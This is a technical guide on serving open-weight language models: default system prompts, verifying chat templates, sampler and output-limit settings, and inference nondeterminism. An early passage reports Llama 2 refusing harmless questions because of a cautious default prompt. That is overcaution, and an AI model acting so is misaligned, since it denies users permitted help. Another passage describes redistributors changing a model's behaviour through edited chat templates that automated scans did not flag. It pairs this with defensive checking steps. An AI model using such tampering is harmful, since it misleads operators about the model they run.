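When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, its example code added a system prompt to every conversation. Users reported that the models refused harmless questions, and Meta cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as an example of the cause. After its own evaluation, Meta recommended removing the system prompt from the default settings but kept the text as an example for people who wanted to experiment. Meta gave no refusal rates in its notice. It also advised operators to keep using separate safety classifiers, which check text for harmful content.

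A refusal rate measured with the old default doesn't describe a server running the new one, even though the weights did not change. The forum template with the flag can still produce either prompt.

Meta's advice for later models has varied. For the Llama 3.2 vision models, pcuenq's *Update chat template* added support for user-supplied system prompts, but a member of Meta's Llama team recommended against using one unless the request includes tools. For Llama 4, Meta again suggested a system prompt. Its documentation, copied in *Suggested System Prompt*, recommends a good one to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. Meta had removed an earlier system prompt for the same reason, so you can't infer much about a model's refusals from whether it has a system prompt unless you know the text.

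A default prompt can also change how often a model uses tools. Llama Stack's *feat* replaced the default prompt for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 in Meta's toolkit for building applications, on the grounds that the old one made the models too eager to call tools. With the old prompt, the model called a tool on all 20 test questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. It made 70 calls in total and got 4 questions right. The number of calls doesn't prove the model was too eager, since looking things up is a reasonable way to answer such questions, and 20 questions are too few to measure accuracy well.

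Fogel and colleagues tested how safety instructions affect refusals. They ran one model per family four ways, with safety text in the system prompt, in the chat template, in both, and in neither. Using both raised the refusal rate on jailbreak prompts by 12.5% on average, and no model refused any harmless questions.

The researchers added this safety text themselves, so the result doesn't measure any developer's default. The harmless questions came from SQuAD, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles. Few of them are likely to look dangerous, so the test might well have missed the problem Llama 2's users reported. To find out what a default prompt does, an operator should run both kinds of question with and without it, and include harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

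### Comparing a template with the developer's

Fogel and colleagues also showed that someone who redistributes a model can change its behaviour by editing the bundled template, without changing the weights. Hugging Face's automated scans did not flag their edited files, so an operator who downloads a converted model has to check the template separately.

The evaluator first extracts the template. A GGUF file stores it in the `tokenizer.chat_template` metadata field. The developer's version is in the original repository, either in its own file or in the tokenizer's configuration file, and some repositories have both. The configuration file stores the template as a JSON string, so the evaluator has to decode it before comparing it with the GGUF version.

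The evaluator then hashes each text with a function such as SHA-256, whose output changes if a single character changes. If the hashes match, the templates are the same. Hashes of the whole GGUF file can't be used for this comparison, because conversion changes the file even if the template stays the same. A file hash from the redistributor shows only that the download is intact.

Templates with different hashes may differ by anything from an extra line break to a new instruction, so the next step is to compare them line by line. Changes in spacing matter only if they reach the prompt, which rendering both templates will show. Any text the edited template adds, any default it changes and any condition that controls these additions or changes needs an explanation. Rendering a few test conversations isn't enough, because they may not reach every branch of a long template.

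Most differences probably have innocent explanations, and volunteers often announce the changes they make. scchow's template changes Qwen3.8's default effort from `xhigh` to `medium`. *Revised Qwen Chat Templates* turns reasoning off by default. Hugging Face's *Qwen Sharp Chat Templates* adds instructions to answer tersely after the caller's system prompt, and some GGUF and MLX versions of Qwen models include an edition of this template. Hugging Face's *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* keeps `xhigh` as the default and accepts "high" as another name for it. Two people who download the same Qwen model from different sources can therefore get different amounts of reasoning, or a different style of answer, without changing any settings.

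Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 model repositories. The count includes developers' own templates for different models, so it doesn't show how many are altered copies. Companies routinely edit templates to add their own system prompts or safety rules, and an automatic comparison with the developer's template would flag those edits too. Fogel and colleagues conclude that such comparisons produce too many false alarms to work across a whole platform. Comparison is much more practical for an operator with a handful of models, who can read each difference once and load the developer's template in place of any copy whose differences nobody can explain.

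An unmodified copy can also fail the check if the developer's template has changed since the copy was made. A commit co-authored by Quentin Gallouédec edited the official template for gpt-oss-20b on August 9, 2025, days after the model's release. A GGUF file made before that date would contain the older template, so the evaluator should compare it with the revision that was current when the file was made and then decide whether to update the template.

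## Setting the sampler and output limits

Two servers can give a model identical tokens and still produce different replies, because their settings for choosing the next token and limiting reply length can differ. An operator can send all of these few settings with every request, but many people leave them to the engine, and engines differ in their default values and in the order they apply the settings.

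### What each setting does

For each candidate token i, the model produces a logit zᵢ, which the softmax function turns into a probability pᵢ. The sampler changes the logits or removes candidates by these rules:

| Setting | Rule | Value that turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature T | pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) | 1 |
| Top-k | Keep the k most probable tokens | 0 in llama.cpp, −1 in SGLang |
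| Top-p | Keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p | 1 |
| Min-p | Keep token i if pᵢ is at least m times the top token's probability | 0 |
| Repetition penalty θ | If the token has already appeared, replace zᵢ with zᵢ / θ (or zᵢ × θ if zᵢ is negative) | 1 |
| Presence penalty α, frequency penalty β | If the token has already appeared c times, replace zᵢ with zᵢ − α − βc | 0 |

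These definitions follow SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, except for the repetition penalty, which is described there only as scaling the logits. For that penalty, the table gives the usual rule. At temperature 0 the first formula would divide by zero, so engines switch to greedy decoding.

Suppose four candidates have logits of 5, 4, 3 and 2. Temperature changes their probabilities as follows:

| Logit | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6 |
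|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.4% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.5% |

At temperature 1.0, a token whose logit is 1 lower than another's is 2.7 times less likely to be sampled. At 0.6, the difference becomes 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, and the token is 5.3 times less likely. With four candidates whose logits are spaced 1 apart, this change lowers the combined probability of the two least likely from about 12% to 3.4%.

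The filters then shorten the list. At temperature 1.0, a top-k of 2 keeps the first two candidates. A top-p of 0.95 keeps three, because the first two add up to only 88.1% and the third brings the total to 96.8%. A min-p of 0.05 removes any token less than a twentieth as likely as the top one. The cutoff here is 3.22%, so the fourth candidate, at 3.21%, is removed. The sampler rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to 100% and draws one token at random.

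### Why the order matters

By default, llama.cpp's server applies the penalties first, then top-k, top-p and min-p, and the temperature last, according to Debian's manual, *llama-server*. The engine mistral.rs applies the temperature first, then top-k, then top-p or min-p, and the penalties last, according to its guide, *Sampling parameters*. Transformers also applies the temperature before the filters.

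With the four candidates above, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the order of the temperature and top-p steps changes the result. If the filter comes first, it uses the probabilities at temperature 1.0 and keeps three candidates, which have probabilities of 81.7%, 15.4% and 2.9% after the temperature is applied. If the temperature comes first, the top two already add up to 96.5%, so the filter removes the third. With the same settings, the third token therefore has a 2.9% chance in one engine and no chance in the other.

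Above 1.0 the effect reverses. At temperature 1.5, an engine that applies the temperature first keeps all four candidates, while llama.cpp still keeps three. The same high temperature therefore gives less varied output in llama.cpp than in such an engine. At 1.0 the order of the steps makes no difference, so a recommendation of 1.0 carries over between engines better than one of 0.6.

The order also affects the penalties. Dividing by a repetition penalty and by the temperature gives the same result in either order, but the order matters for a presence penalty, which is subtracted. At temperature 0.6, subtracting a presence penalty of 1 before dividing by the temperature has the same effect as subtracting 1.67 afterwards. An engine that applies penalties last has already fixed its shortlist, so only another token on that list can be chosen instead of a penalised one. An operator can change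 llama.cpp's order with the `--samplers` flag.

### How a repetition penalty changes an answer

Suppose the right next token has a logit of 25 and the runner-up has 24. Without a repetition penalty, greedy decoding picks the right token, and sampling between the two picks it 73% of the time. If the right token has already appeared in the text and the runner-up hasn't, a penalty of 1.1 cuts the right token's logit to 25 / 1.1 = 22.7. Greedy decoding then picks the runner-up, and sampling picks it 78% of the time.

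The penalty's effect depends on the size of the logits as well as the gap between them. Softmax uses only the gap, so logits of 5 and 4 also give probabilities of 73% and 27%. But dividing 5 by 1.1 gives 4.5, which is still higher than 4, so the right token stays ahead. A penalty of 1.1 takes 2.3 off a logit of 25 but less than 0.5 off a logit of 5, so the same setting can be mild for one model and severe for another with higher logits.

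Such a flip does the most damage in step-by-step reasoning. A model that has worked out a subtotal of 36 has to write 36 again in the next line to use it, and the penalty lowers the scores of the correct digits but not the scores of wrong digits that haven't appeared yet. One wrong digit carries into every later step, which is consistent with the distilled DeepSeek model scoring higher on GSM8K without Ollama's penalty.

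The same repetition penalty value can also apply to different stretches of text. By default, llama.cpp and Ollama check only the last 64 tokens, so they penalise repeating a number from the previous line but not one from the beginning of a long solution. SGLang applies its penalty to previously generated tokens, and its page describes no such window.

Switching every penalty off isn't a safe rule, though, because some developers recommend one, as Alibaba does for Qwen2.5 1.5B. When Ollama first ran the small Qwen 3.5 models, they repeated themselves because they had no presence penalty, according to PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models, Fixes GPU/CPU Split & MLX Crashes* (2026), a news item that relays Ollama's release notes. Users might have to download the models again to get the fix, which suggests that Ollama stored the new value in the model's package. A presence penalty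 subtracts the same amount from the logit of every repeated token, so the penalty doesn't depend on the logit's size.

### Developers' settings and engine defaults

Masoudian and colleagues listed the settings each framework used when their program supplied none. The table compares the developer's values, as transformers loads them, with Ollama's. The last row comes from Moonshot.

| Model and source of the settings | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty |
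|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, developer | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Ollama 0.31.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, developer | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Ollama 0.31.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, developer | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Ollama 0.31.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, developer | 1.0 | 0.95 | Not given | Not given |

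Ollama's Gemma package uses Google's temperature, top-p and top-k. Its Llama and Qwen packages used Ollama's general values, which are looser than the developers' in most columns. The first three models are small and no longer new, so an operator should look up the current file for the model in use.

Ollama's default repeat penalty of 1.1 is doubtful, because its Modelfile reference now gives 1.0, which means no penalty. Masoudian and colleagues used a command that lists the values stored with a model and filled in the rest from Ollama's built-in defaults, so their 1.1 may be an assumption about those defaults. The reference isn't fully reliable either, since it still gives the old default context length of 2,048 tokens. An operator can settle this by sending the same long maths problem three times at temperature 0, with the penalty unset, then at 1.0, then at 1.1, and checking whether the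 first reply matches the second or the third.

When neither the request nor the model supplies a value, each engine uses a constant:

| Engine | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Output limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.8.5, called from Python | 1.0 | 1.0 | Off | 16 tokens |
| SGLang, native endpoint | 1.0 | 1.0 | Off | 128 tokens |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 | None |
| llama.cpp server | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | None |

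llama.cpp's server also applies a min-p of 0.05, while Ollama and SGLang leave min-p off. Someone who copies a developer's temperature, top-p and top-k into llama.cpp therefore still has an additional filter. If the top token has a 90% chance, that filter removes every token below 4.5%. Setting min-p to 0 removes it.

### How much the settings matter

The best evidence on sampler defaults comes from the variance figures of Masoudian and colleagues. More than nine tenths of the increase in variance between matched settings and full defaults came from letting each framework use its own output limit. On average, the output limit raised variance far more than the temperature and filters combined.

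The average includes a large effect on one model, Llama. On the factual benchmarks, its mean distance from the reference rose from 2.1 to 9.5 points when the frameworks switched to their own sampler values. The distances for Gemma and Qwen barely changed, even though Qwen's developer settings differ from vLLM's about as much as Llama's do. So a large difference in settings doesn't reliably predict a large difference in scores. The unexplained differences between transformers and its pipeline wrapper also appear in these runs, so part of Llama's increase may have a cause other than the sampler values.

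After Moonshot released K2 Thinking, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. The company's post *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong decoding parameters. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode in its own service. The post doesn't give the number of cases or the scores before and after the change, and a developer has an interest in blaming other people's settings. But Moonshot probably wouldn't have taken this choice away from paying customers if the effect were minor. Other anomalies remained after the fix and led to the verifier Moonshot now publishes.

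None of this is a controlled test of recommended settings against engine defaults on a large reasoning model, which is the comparison operators would most want.

### Which value wins

An engine usually takes each setting from the first place that supplies it, checking the request, then the operator's launch settings, then the model's generation_config.json, and finally the default in its own code. Modular documents almost the same order for its inference engine, with the user's values first, then the model's file, then the built-in defaults.

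vLLM's server has two launch flags for this. According to vLLM's documentation, `--generation-config` is `auto` by default and loads the model's file. Setting it to `vllm` ignores the file. `--override-generation-config` adds the operator's own values on top of whichever the first flag selected. Suppose an operator serves Llama 3.2 1B and overrides the temperature with 0.5, and a user sends a request that sets only top-p:

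| Setting | Request | Launch override | Model's file | vLLM constant | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Unset | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Top-p | 1.0 | Unset | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-k | Unset | Unset | Unset | Off | Off |

The last row shows how two engines can both follow the developer's file and still use different settings. Llama's file apparently doesn't set top-k, so transformers fills in 50, the value in the earlier table, while vLLM leaves top-k off.

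The engine resolves each setting separately, so a request that changes one keeps the defaults for the others. Qwen2.5-VL came with a file that set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. A user who raised the temperature on a vLLM server to get more varied answers still got the most likely token every time, because the server kept the file's top-k and top-p.

Different rules apply when a programmer calls the engine as a Python library. Masoudian and colleagues write that vLLM ignores the model's file and samples at temperature 1.0. They read that value from SamplingParams, the object a Python program uses to pass its settings, so it applies to their scripts. A vLLM server of about the same age already applied the file by default. Furiosa's *SamplingParams class*, the documentation for a chip maker's engine, describes how the object works in that engine. The engine uses the model's file if the program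 passes no object, and uses only the object if the program passes one. A programmer who creates the object only to raise the output limit therefore also resets the temperature. This seems to have happened in the 256-token runs, where vLLM sampled Llama at 1.0 instead of 0.6.

Hosted services may add their own settings on top of the engine's. Sutro, a company that runs models for its customers, lists a default temperature of 0.75 and an output limit of 1,024 tokens in *Sampling Parameters*. But if a customer supplies any setting, Sutro uses vLLM's defaults for the rest instead of its own. If Sutro's vLLM has the same defaults as the one in the table, setting only top-p would change the temperature to 1.0 and the output limit to 16 tokens. Moonshot's service, by contrast, has fixed values that override the request.

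The default can also change with a new version. In an old vLLM example script, *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, the library ignored the model's generation config file unless the programmer asked for it. According to a comment in the script, this kept the behaviour of earlier releases. The server now loads the file by default. An operator who upgraded across that change without setting sampler values got different sampling from the same weights and requests.

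The simplest defence is to send every value explicitly, including those for settings that should be off. To check which values an engine used, an operator can start vLLM with `--enable-log-requests`, which writes each request's parameters to the log. The log also includes any values that a client application adds on its own. To check the filters, the operator can set `--logprobs-mode` to `processed_logprobs`, which returns the probabilities after the temperature and filters are applied, and compare them with a hand calculation like the one above.

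### Output limits

An output limit, usually called `max_tokens` or `max_new_tokens`, cuts a reply off at a set length. The limit isn't part of the model's input, so the model doesn't shorten its reply to fit. Most benchmarks count a reply as wrong if it ends before the final answer.

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K in vLLM 0.11.0 with greedy decoding and changed only this limit:

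| Output limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score in the first row is one correct answer out of 1,319. The 16-token and 128-token rows match the default limits of vLLM's library and SGLang's native endpoint, so a script that doesn't set the limit could report a score below 5% for a model that gets 93% right. An error that large is easy to notice. The 256-token row is more dangerous, because 52% is a plausible score for a mediocre model and 256 is an ordinary limit in evaluation scripts. Masoudian and colleagues also used 256 tokens, but on short-answer benchmarks that needed fewer tokens.

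When Masoudian and colleagues left every setting at its default, the reference stopped after 20 tokens and vLLM after 16, while Ollama had no limit. Gemma's mean distance from the reference on factual benchmarks rose from 0.4 points with a shared limit to 4.2 without one, and Qwen's rose from 0.8 to 4.7. The different output limits probably caused some of the apparent difference between engines.

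Raising the limit helps only until the replies fit. In a second run, Verma compared limits of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. With the higher limit, seven of the 1,319 answers changed, none from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The average reply grew only from 290 tokens to 293. Verma didn't measure the longest replies, where a high limit could add many more tokens.

Reasoning models need a much higher limit because they can use it up before they reach the answer. When Qwen3-8B ran in thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, its reasoning took all of them. Accuracy was 8.4% rather than zero, presumably because the scoring rule found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. Moonshot's evaluation settings allow 98,304 tokens for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 16,384 for a test of reading text in images. The AIME limit is three times what Pape and colleagues gave their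 reasoning models, so a limit that suits one reasoning model may well cut off another.

An output limit can also come from the model's generation_config.json, where it is easy to overlook. If that file contains `max_new_tokens`, vLLM applies the value as a limit for the whole server. A request can lower this limit but not raise it, whereas it can override the file's other settings.

Without an output limit, Ollama and llama.cpp let a reply run until the model produces a stop token. If the stop token is missing from the settings file, as with Phi-4, the model goes on to produce pages of unrelated text. According to Debian's manual, llama.cpp now takes its context length from the model by default, and discards old text to make room during a long reply only if the operator turns that on. A runaway reply should therefore stop when the context is full, which can take a very long time on a recent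 model.

To choose a limit, Verma suggests trying several on a small set of questions and taking the lowest one where almost no replies hit the limit and accuracy has stopped rising. The evaluator should then confirm it on other questions, and repeat the process for each new model, prompt format and reasoning mode. Servers normally report why each reply ended, so it is easy to count the replies that hit the limit. Any published score should come with that count and, for a reasoning model, the lengths of the reasoning and the answer, reported separately.

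### When to depart from the developer's settings

A developer chooses one set of values for all users, but some users have good reasons to change them. For example, a service that sorts emails into categories gains little from variety. In the example with four candidates, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raises the chance of the top choice from 64% to 81%. The service then makes fewer mistakes when the top choice is right but repeats the same mistake more often when it is wrong, so a lower temperature improves consistency more reliably than accuracy.

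Quantized weights can be another reason to change the developer's settings, because the developer probably tuned them at the original precision. In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user whose four-bit Gemma 4 12B kept looping in its reasoning reported that changing the repetition penalty helped. One user's report is weak evidence, and this user started with a temperature of 0.85 and a top-k of 40, whereas Google's values for Gemma 3 are 1.0 and 64. The thread doesn't show whether the model would also have looped with the developer's settings, so it would have been better to try those first.

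Evaluators often override the temperature as well, using greedy decoding so that repeated runs match. Masoudian and colleagues recommend this for comparing engines, but it doesn't show how a service that samples behaves. Measuring the deployed system requires its real settings and several replies per question. Moonshot averages 32 runs for its AIME score, and Masoudian and colleagues took five replies per question.

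Moonshot's experience is a good reason to keep the developer's values for long reasoning until there is evidence for changing them. An operator who wants different values can test them against the recommended ones on a few hundred real tasks, changing one value at a time, drawing several replies per task, and comparing the results task by task. The test set should also include requests the model ought to refuse, because a sampler setting that improves ordinary answers can also change refusals.

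## Judging numerical differences between kernels, batches and caches

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports 1,000 replies from Qwen3 235B to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

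### How rounding changes a token

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, is rounded to fit. The total rounding error depends on which numbers the computer adds first.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the order of addition can change a sum in BF16, a common 16-bit format for model weights. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 (1/128) apart. Suppose a kernel adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1. In the 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total.

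The steps get wider as the numbers get larger. This table gives the step for numbers between 16 and 32, and how much more probable a token becomes if its logit rises by one step.

| Format | Fraction bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Effect of one step on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 1.000002 times |
| FP16 | 10 | 1/64 | 1.016 times |
| BF16 | 7 | 1/8 | 1.133 times |

In FP16, two tokens whose probabilities differ by less than about 1% will often have the same logit. In BF16, two tokens can have the same logit even when their probabilities differ by more than 10%.

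Yuan and colleagues show how a small numerical difference can change a reply. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, the two tied at about 46.65%, and the model wrote "have". The ratio of the probabilities in the first run is 1.133, so the logit for "know" was higher by one BF16 step for values between 16 and 32. When two tokens tie, the engine's tie-breaking rule determines which one is chosen, and Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy's rule differs from PyTorch's.

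When a numerical difference changes one token, every later token depends on the changed one. A model that answers directly may only phrase a sentence differently, but a reasoning model can take a different approach to the problem. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in vLLM under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With greedy decoding in BF16, the length of the distilled DeepSeek 7B model's answers to AIME 2024 questions had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the 12 setups. For Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't write out long reasoning first, the average was 211 tokens.

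### What changes the order of the sums

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. Its engineers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, and every bit of the results matched. They also point out that a model's forward pass uses none of the operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first. If a server received the same requests at the same moments, it would produce the same text.

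The server groups whatever requests arrive into batches, so the batch size varies, and a kernel divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, though not on what the other users wrote.

Verma tested one prompt on Qwen3-8B alone and in batches of up to 128. In a batch of eight, the reply changed at token 58, while the larger batches matched the single run. When he repeated the test five times, the model produced only one distinct reply, so a single test with one prompt is weak evidence of how often batching changes replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 3.8 different replies across the same kinds of batch. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical change might send a token to a different one. Verma didn't record which sub-networks the model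 used, and the two models differ in other ways.

Servers also split long prompts into chunks so that other users don't have to wait. Attention, the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens, then uses some keys and values from the cache and some that are new. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32. If it handles 80 cached entries and 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks and two blocks. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four blocks and adds the numbers in a different order.

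Prefix caching creates the same situation, because the engine processes a cached prompt differently from one it computes from scratch. In Verma's tests, turning it on changed the output text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three model families. It also made one workload with a long shared prefix run 1.74 times as fast, so few operators will want to turn it off.

Compiled GPU graphs can cause numerical differences because the engine records them in advance for fixed shapes. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) traces one case in SGLang, where the recorded graphs use wider tables to look up cached entries. The extra width made the attention kernel divide its work differently, although the valid entries were the same.

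Numerical differences also depend on the hardware. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on the L40S, but not consistently on the A100.

### Different text, similar scores

The best evidence on how much the output text can change comes from comparing attention kernels. Verma ran 256 GSM8K questions in vLLM 0.11.0 with greedy decoding and switched between two widely used sets of attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer.

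| Comparison | Prompts with different text |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, same kernels run again | 0.86% |
| Qwen3-8B, kernels switched | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, kernels switched | 39.1% |
| Mistral 7B, kernels switched | 43.0% |

The repeated runs show that the switch caused nearly all of the change. The Llama and Mistral figures come from runs with a 256-token limit, which cuts many answers short, but Qwen's figure was almost the same at that limit (52.0%).

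Scores changed far less than the generated text. Qwen3-8B got 90.2% right with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma rightly doesn't treat this as proof that FlashInfer is better. If only six answers switched between right and wrong, all in FlashInfer's favor, a two-sided McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.03. If 14 switched, ten in its favor and four against, the p-value would be 0.18. More than half the texts differed, so the second case seems more likely. Verma's prefix-caching test also left accuracy almost unchanged.

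Verma self-published the book, so his figures need more caution than a reviewed study's. However, he reports the conditions of each run and says when an earlier result failed to repeat.

The NeurIPS paper by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the distilled DeepSeek 7B model was tested on the 500 maths problems in MATH500, its output text differed between at least some of the 12 setups for 99.6% of the questions, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points. The paper emphasises the standard deviation on AIME, which was 9.15 points, but AIME has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so this amounts to fewer than three problems.

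### Differences in quantized models

Integer arithmetic seems like a way to avoid numerical differences between kernels, since integers add up to the same total in any order. Chen (2026) tested this in *The Integer Alibi* on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that he had converted to INT8, an 8-bit integer format. He changed only one environment variable in vLLM 0.27.1, which made it use a different kernel for the INT8 multiplications.

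The two kernels never produced the same continuation for any prompt in tests of 8, 16 and 64 prompts. When Chen restarted the smaller model and ran eight prompts again, each kernel reproduced its earlier output, so neither was random.

The differences arose after the integer sums, because the kernels differ in how they multiply each total by two scale factors and round the result to BF16. The sums themselves did not overflow, since a 32-bit total can hold values up to about 2.1 billion and the largest one Chen observed was about 2.4 million. With identical inputs, about five output values in a million differed, and never by more than one BF16 step.

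Chen confirmed the cause by rounding the weights' scale factors to powers of two, since multiplying by a power of two normally introduces no rounding error. Both kernels then produced identical text for all 24 prompts he tried. He doesn't recommend this as a fix, because it changes the model and he didn't measure the changed model's accuracy.

Chen had both kernels score the same finished passages to see how such small differences change text. The kernels ranked different tokens first at 4.7% of 16,384 positions. Among the tenth of positions where the top two tokens were closest, they disagreed 34% of the time. Disagreement became less common as the gap between the top two tokens grew, and reached zero at gaps above about 9.

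For FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, the share of output values that differed between two kernels rose from 8% to 53% as Chen increased the number of terms in each sum from 512 to 32,768. He found no such growth for INT8, but he ran that test only once.

These results come from one author, one consumer graphics card and one model family, and include no task scores. They still matter for anyone documenting a quantized model, because vLLM picks the kernel at load time and records its choice only in the debug log. Two servers with the same engine version and weights can run different kernels.

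### Fixes and what they cost

The most direct fix is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention over 1,000 cached entries, an ordinary kernel may use four groups of 250 in one run and more or fewer groups in another, depending on how many GPU cores are free. Thinking Machines Lab's version always uses three groups of 256 and one of 232. It also updates the cache before running attention, so cached and new entries go through the same sums.

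With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was much slower. One GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the engineers improved the attention kernel. They had not tried hard to optimise the code, and the matrix multiplications alone lost only about 20% of their speed.

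vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang a deterministic one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the latter, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

Computing in higher precision also reduces these differences. When Yuan and colleagues used FP32, the distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME did not vary across the 12 setups. Rounding differences became rare but did not disappear, and 24% of the model's answers to the hardest programming problems still differed somewhere. FP32 also took about twice the memory and time of BF16. The researchers' method, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so it needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

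Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if only a few need repeatable output. Turning off dynamic batching also makes output repeatable, but it severely reduces throughput. Their system keeps the ordinary kernels, checks the generated tokens in a computation of fixed shape, and rolls back when the check fails.

None of these methods guarantees bit-for-bit identical results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that does guarantee them by using only one standardised multiply-and-add operation, which gives the same result on every chip.

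### What the deterministic modes miss

Batch size is only one of the things that vary, so Qin and colleagues tested whether the engines' deterministic modes also cover the others. Their stricter requirement was that two requests with the same model, deployment configuration, prompt and sampler state must get bitwise-identical logits at every position.

They made 784 comparisons per model, all in BF16 on one Nvidia H200. They varied the batch in 296 and the chunk size in 90. In 384, they compared logits from token-by-token generation with logits from processing the same text as a prompt. In the other 14, they compared prompts with and without a cached prefix.

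On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM 0.28.0's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784. SGLang 0.5.19's deterministic mode did too with FlashAttention 3, but with kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, it matched in only 3 of the 384 generation comparisons. The results for Gemma 3 4B were much worse:

| Engine and mode | Attention kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Generation (of 384) | Prefix (of 14) |
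|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

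Qin and colleagues found the causes of some of the mismatches. Some of Gemma's layers look back over only a limited window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to decide whether to hide older tokens, and that decision also changes how it divides the sums. A long request from one user can therefore alter the numbers for a short request from another. In SGLang, the Triton kernels for reading a prompt and for generating tokens use different algorithms, which accounts for the 3 out of 384. In vLLM's Triton kernel, splitting a prompt can add a block in which every token is hidden. Processing that block can reset a running maximum to zero and change later rounding.

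Vosti, the researchers' own engine, avoids this by choosing its kernels based on the model and hardware and never changing them while it runs. It reuses a cached prefix only after checking that the tokens match exactly. The researchers also wrote a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change the logits. The proof relies on a separate check of the kernels and assumes that the compiler and GPU work correctly. Vosti matched on all 784 comparisons for each of seven Llama and Gemma models.

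It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both engines' default modes. It currently runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't run many of the largest open-weight models.

The mismatch counts exaggerate what an ordinary user would notice. The prompts were random tokens, with lengths chosen to hit the boundaries where kernels change their behaviour, and a comparison failed if a single bit differed, even if the same token still ranked first. The test also checks only determinism, not correctness, so an engine that always returned zeros would pass it, as Qin and colleagues note.

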